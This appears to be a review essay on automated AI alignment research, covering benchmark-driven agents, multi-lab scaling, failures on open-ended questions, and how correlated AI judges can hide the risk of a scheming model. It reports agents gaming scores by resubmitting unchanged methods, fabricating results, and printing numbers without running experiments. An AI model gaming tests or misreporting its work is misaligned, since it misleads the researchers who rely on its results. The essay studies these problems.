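A monitoring program detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, which deliberately exploits the optimizer's curse. Only one such attempt reached the top three for the failure it addressed. Resubmitting would work much better with a noisier test.

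Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark, such as one that is new or too rare in today's models for anyone to have measured. Some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so agents could try far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

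They did try the method on a much more capable model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result scored 65% in Petri's tests of all ten failures, while the version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The agent had been improving its score on those same tests, so 65% may overstate its success.

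#### Three laboratories instead of one

Schmidgall and Moor tested whether more research produces more progress. They asked agents to find prompting techniques that would raise a small model's score on 500 mathematics problems, starting from 70.2%. One automated laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2%. Three laboratories that shared their papers wrote 120 in total and reached 79.8%.

The extra 80 papers improved the best result by eight problems out of 500 and raised the cost from $92 to $280. This fits the milder reading of the claim, that returns shrink. The three laboratories progressed faster than the single laboratory, reaching 76.2% after seven papers instead of 23. The count of seven seems to be per laboratory. If so, the three had written about 21 papers between them, and they saved time but hardly any work.

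The ability to build on earlier work mattered more than tripling the output. A laboratory that could not read its own previous papers stalled at about 74%, more than four percentage points below the one that could.

Even these gains are less certain than they look, because Schmidgall and Moor chose the best technique by its score on the same 500 problems. When they tried the single laboratory's best technique on five models, the average score on those problems rose only from 82.3% to 83.3%, though the stronger models had less room to improve. Agents also sometimes made up results or wrote programs that printed plausible numbers without running the experiment, so people had to inspect each program and its output before trusting a score.

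### Open-ended questions

The agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that could make an AI model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the AI model, and separate computing power for experiments.

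The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They then graded the agents' two papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had enough ideas but failed when deciding which to keep. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, and they completed all the engineering, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on it. But they tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Since they began with their most ambitious idea and worked down, they ended up with the least ambitious. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.

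Suppose a quick test of a good idea gives a positive result only 30% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one negative result will lose 70% of its good ideas, while one that runs three independent tests before giving up will lose 34%. Both agents could have afforded the extra tests, because each finished with more than half of its budget for using the model unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The main reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

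High scores from an AI reviewer are not reassuring either. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system whose papers scored 5.75 with an AI reviewer, compared with at most 3.30 for papers from earlier systems. They still found important limitations when they inspected the papers, as did reviewers at a conference for AI-written work. They warn that developers could tune a system to please the reviewer. Human reviewers can also overrate research before it is done. Their ratings of AI-generated ideas fell after people carried the ideas out.

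Chen's and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the model cannot explain why one group succeeded and the other failed. But the tasks differed in more than how people checked them, and the open-ended questions may have been harder. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, produced nearly all the same failures.

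### How automated alignment research could mislead people

People judge some alignment work by a number, but as Carlsmith points out, they can judge other alignment work only by argument. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating both kinds could leave people confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents don't sabotage anything.

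They imagine each generation of agents producing evidence about the next. Someone must combine this evidence to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. This involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write down a rule for it. But it is hard to judge what an experiment on a model organism implies about a much more capable system, because nobody can safely observe the behaviour that would settle it. It is also hard to judge how much a set of related findings proves as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues also class choosing between research directions as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

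Agents will make mistakes on these tasks, as people do, but theirs may be harder to find. Training on people's approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Other mistakes may be so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that shows the model being tested that the test is for scheming. Agents also produce more research than people can review carefully. In physics, later experiments usually expose such errors, but alignment researchers may not get a second try.

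#### Averaging judges who make the same mistakes

Asking more judges, which people often do when judgement is unreliable, works less well when the judges are AI agents, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers also share biases, and that research papers share methods and assumptions.

The effect on an average is simple to calculate. Suppose *k* judges rate a research direction, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation *c*. The variance of the average is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*², which simplifies to

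σ² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*).

As the number of judges grows, only the second term shrinks towards zero, so at least the fraction *c* of one judge's error variance always remains. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges leave 28% of the variance and a hundred leave 21%. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges leave 50.5%, slightly more than the 50% left by two judges whose errors are uncorrelated.

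#### Ten papers with one assumption

The same problem can make a growing body of good evidence misleading. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. If the shared theory is true, a paper gives a reassuring result 90% of the time when the system is not scheming and 30% of the time when it is. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case every paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming.

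| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if people treat the papers as independent | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After ten papers, people who overlook that they all assume the same theory will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 5,000, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. The last five papers hardly change the correct estimate. An experiment testing the theory would be worth far more than ten more papers that assume it.

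A careful reader could give less weight to papers that share an obvious assumption, such as two that use the same interpretability technique. But some shared assumptions go unnoticed. People could also rely on a few key papers and ignore the rest, but then they have to trust whoever picked them.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly agents' errors correlate, which Bowkis and colleagues do not measure. The agents in Chen's study used a narrow range of methods, which suggests that copies of one model produce similar ideas. But those agents had also read the same literature survey and one another's results, which would lead people to choose similar methods too.

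### How much alignment work can avoid fuzzy tasks

In his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike replies to part of this worry. He accepts that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic's work on fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025. But he thinks much useful alignment research avoids such tasks, because researchers have already found ways to measure it.

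Researchers can measure, for example, how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, or how often an automated attacker defeats a safeguard. Anthropic uses an auditing agent to tempt its models into misbehaving, and a second model to judge the result. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available, and reports that it helped the company improve its models considerably during 2025. After some fairly simple changes to training, one type of serious misbehaviour almost disappeared from the tests.

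He also suggests ways to manage without good research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Agents could try many ideas, including ones that someone with better taste would skip. People could then filter the findings and have agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. Decisions that need taste take up only a small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating everything else would still let them do much more.

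Chen's results support Leike where benchmarks exist. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much it matters, since a funder can choose in an afternoon the direction that fifty people will follow for three years. Replication also has the limit described by the formula for averaging. Repeating an experiment will expose a lucky result, but if the experiment rests on a false assumption, the same model will probably get the same wrong answer again.

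A reader of Leike's essay adds that fuzzy judgement is spread throughout research. An agent writing ordinary code still decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. People cannot check all these decisions or easily separate them from the rest of the work.

Leike's better argument, a version of the one he made in 2022, is that agents only need to do alignment research as well as people do, at a level people can still understand. This makes grading superhuman work less urgent, but it does less to address shared errors.

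### Whether AI makes selection cheap too

DeBardeleben expects the limits on science to change as machine reasoning becomes plentiful. He predicts that researchers will have more hypotheses than they can use, but will lack a good way to choose among them, access to experiments, well-supported conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. In his example, agents propose ten thousand materials for an extreme environment and simulations reduce the list to forty. The programme can make six of them, and only two fit the schedule of the instrument that would test them.

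He raises the serious objection that choosing and checking also involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

The objection is a good one for much of alignment research. Experiments on current models run entirely on computers, so agents can speed up testing as well as idea generation, as they did in Chen's study. But researchers have no measurements of how a superhuman system would behave. A good theory can partly make up for missing measurements. Engineers can calculate what load an unbuilt bridge will bear, for example, but they use theories that have been tested on many other bridges.

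A check can also become easier to run without being accurate enough to replace experiments. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of protein design, where researchers use AI predictions of a protein's shape to choose which designs to make. In one study, a substantial share of the designs that passed this kind of screening were false positives, so researchers still had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked.

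The earlier model gave a field 100 very noisy observations. If AI made checking cheaper, so that the same money bought 1,000 unbiased observations, the expected value of the field's best choice would rise from 0.89 to about 1.6. The best number of directions to test would also rise, from about 10 to about 30.

If the evaluators share the bias described earlier, whose variance is three times that of the true values, the same tenfold increase raises the result only from 0.66 to about 1.0. The gain is roughly half as large because the extra observations contain the same bias.
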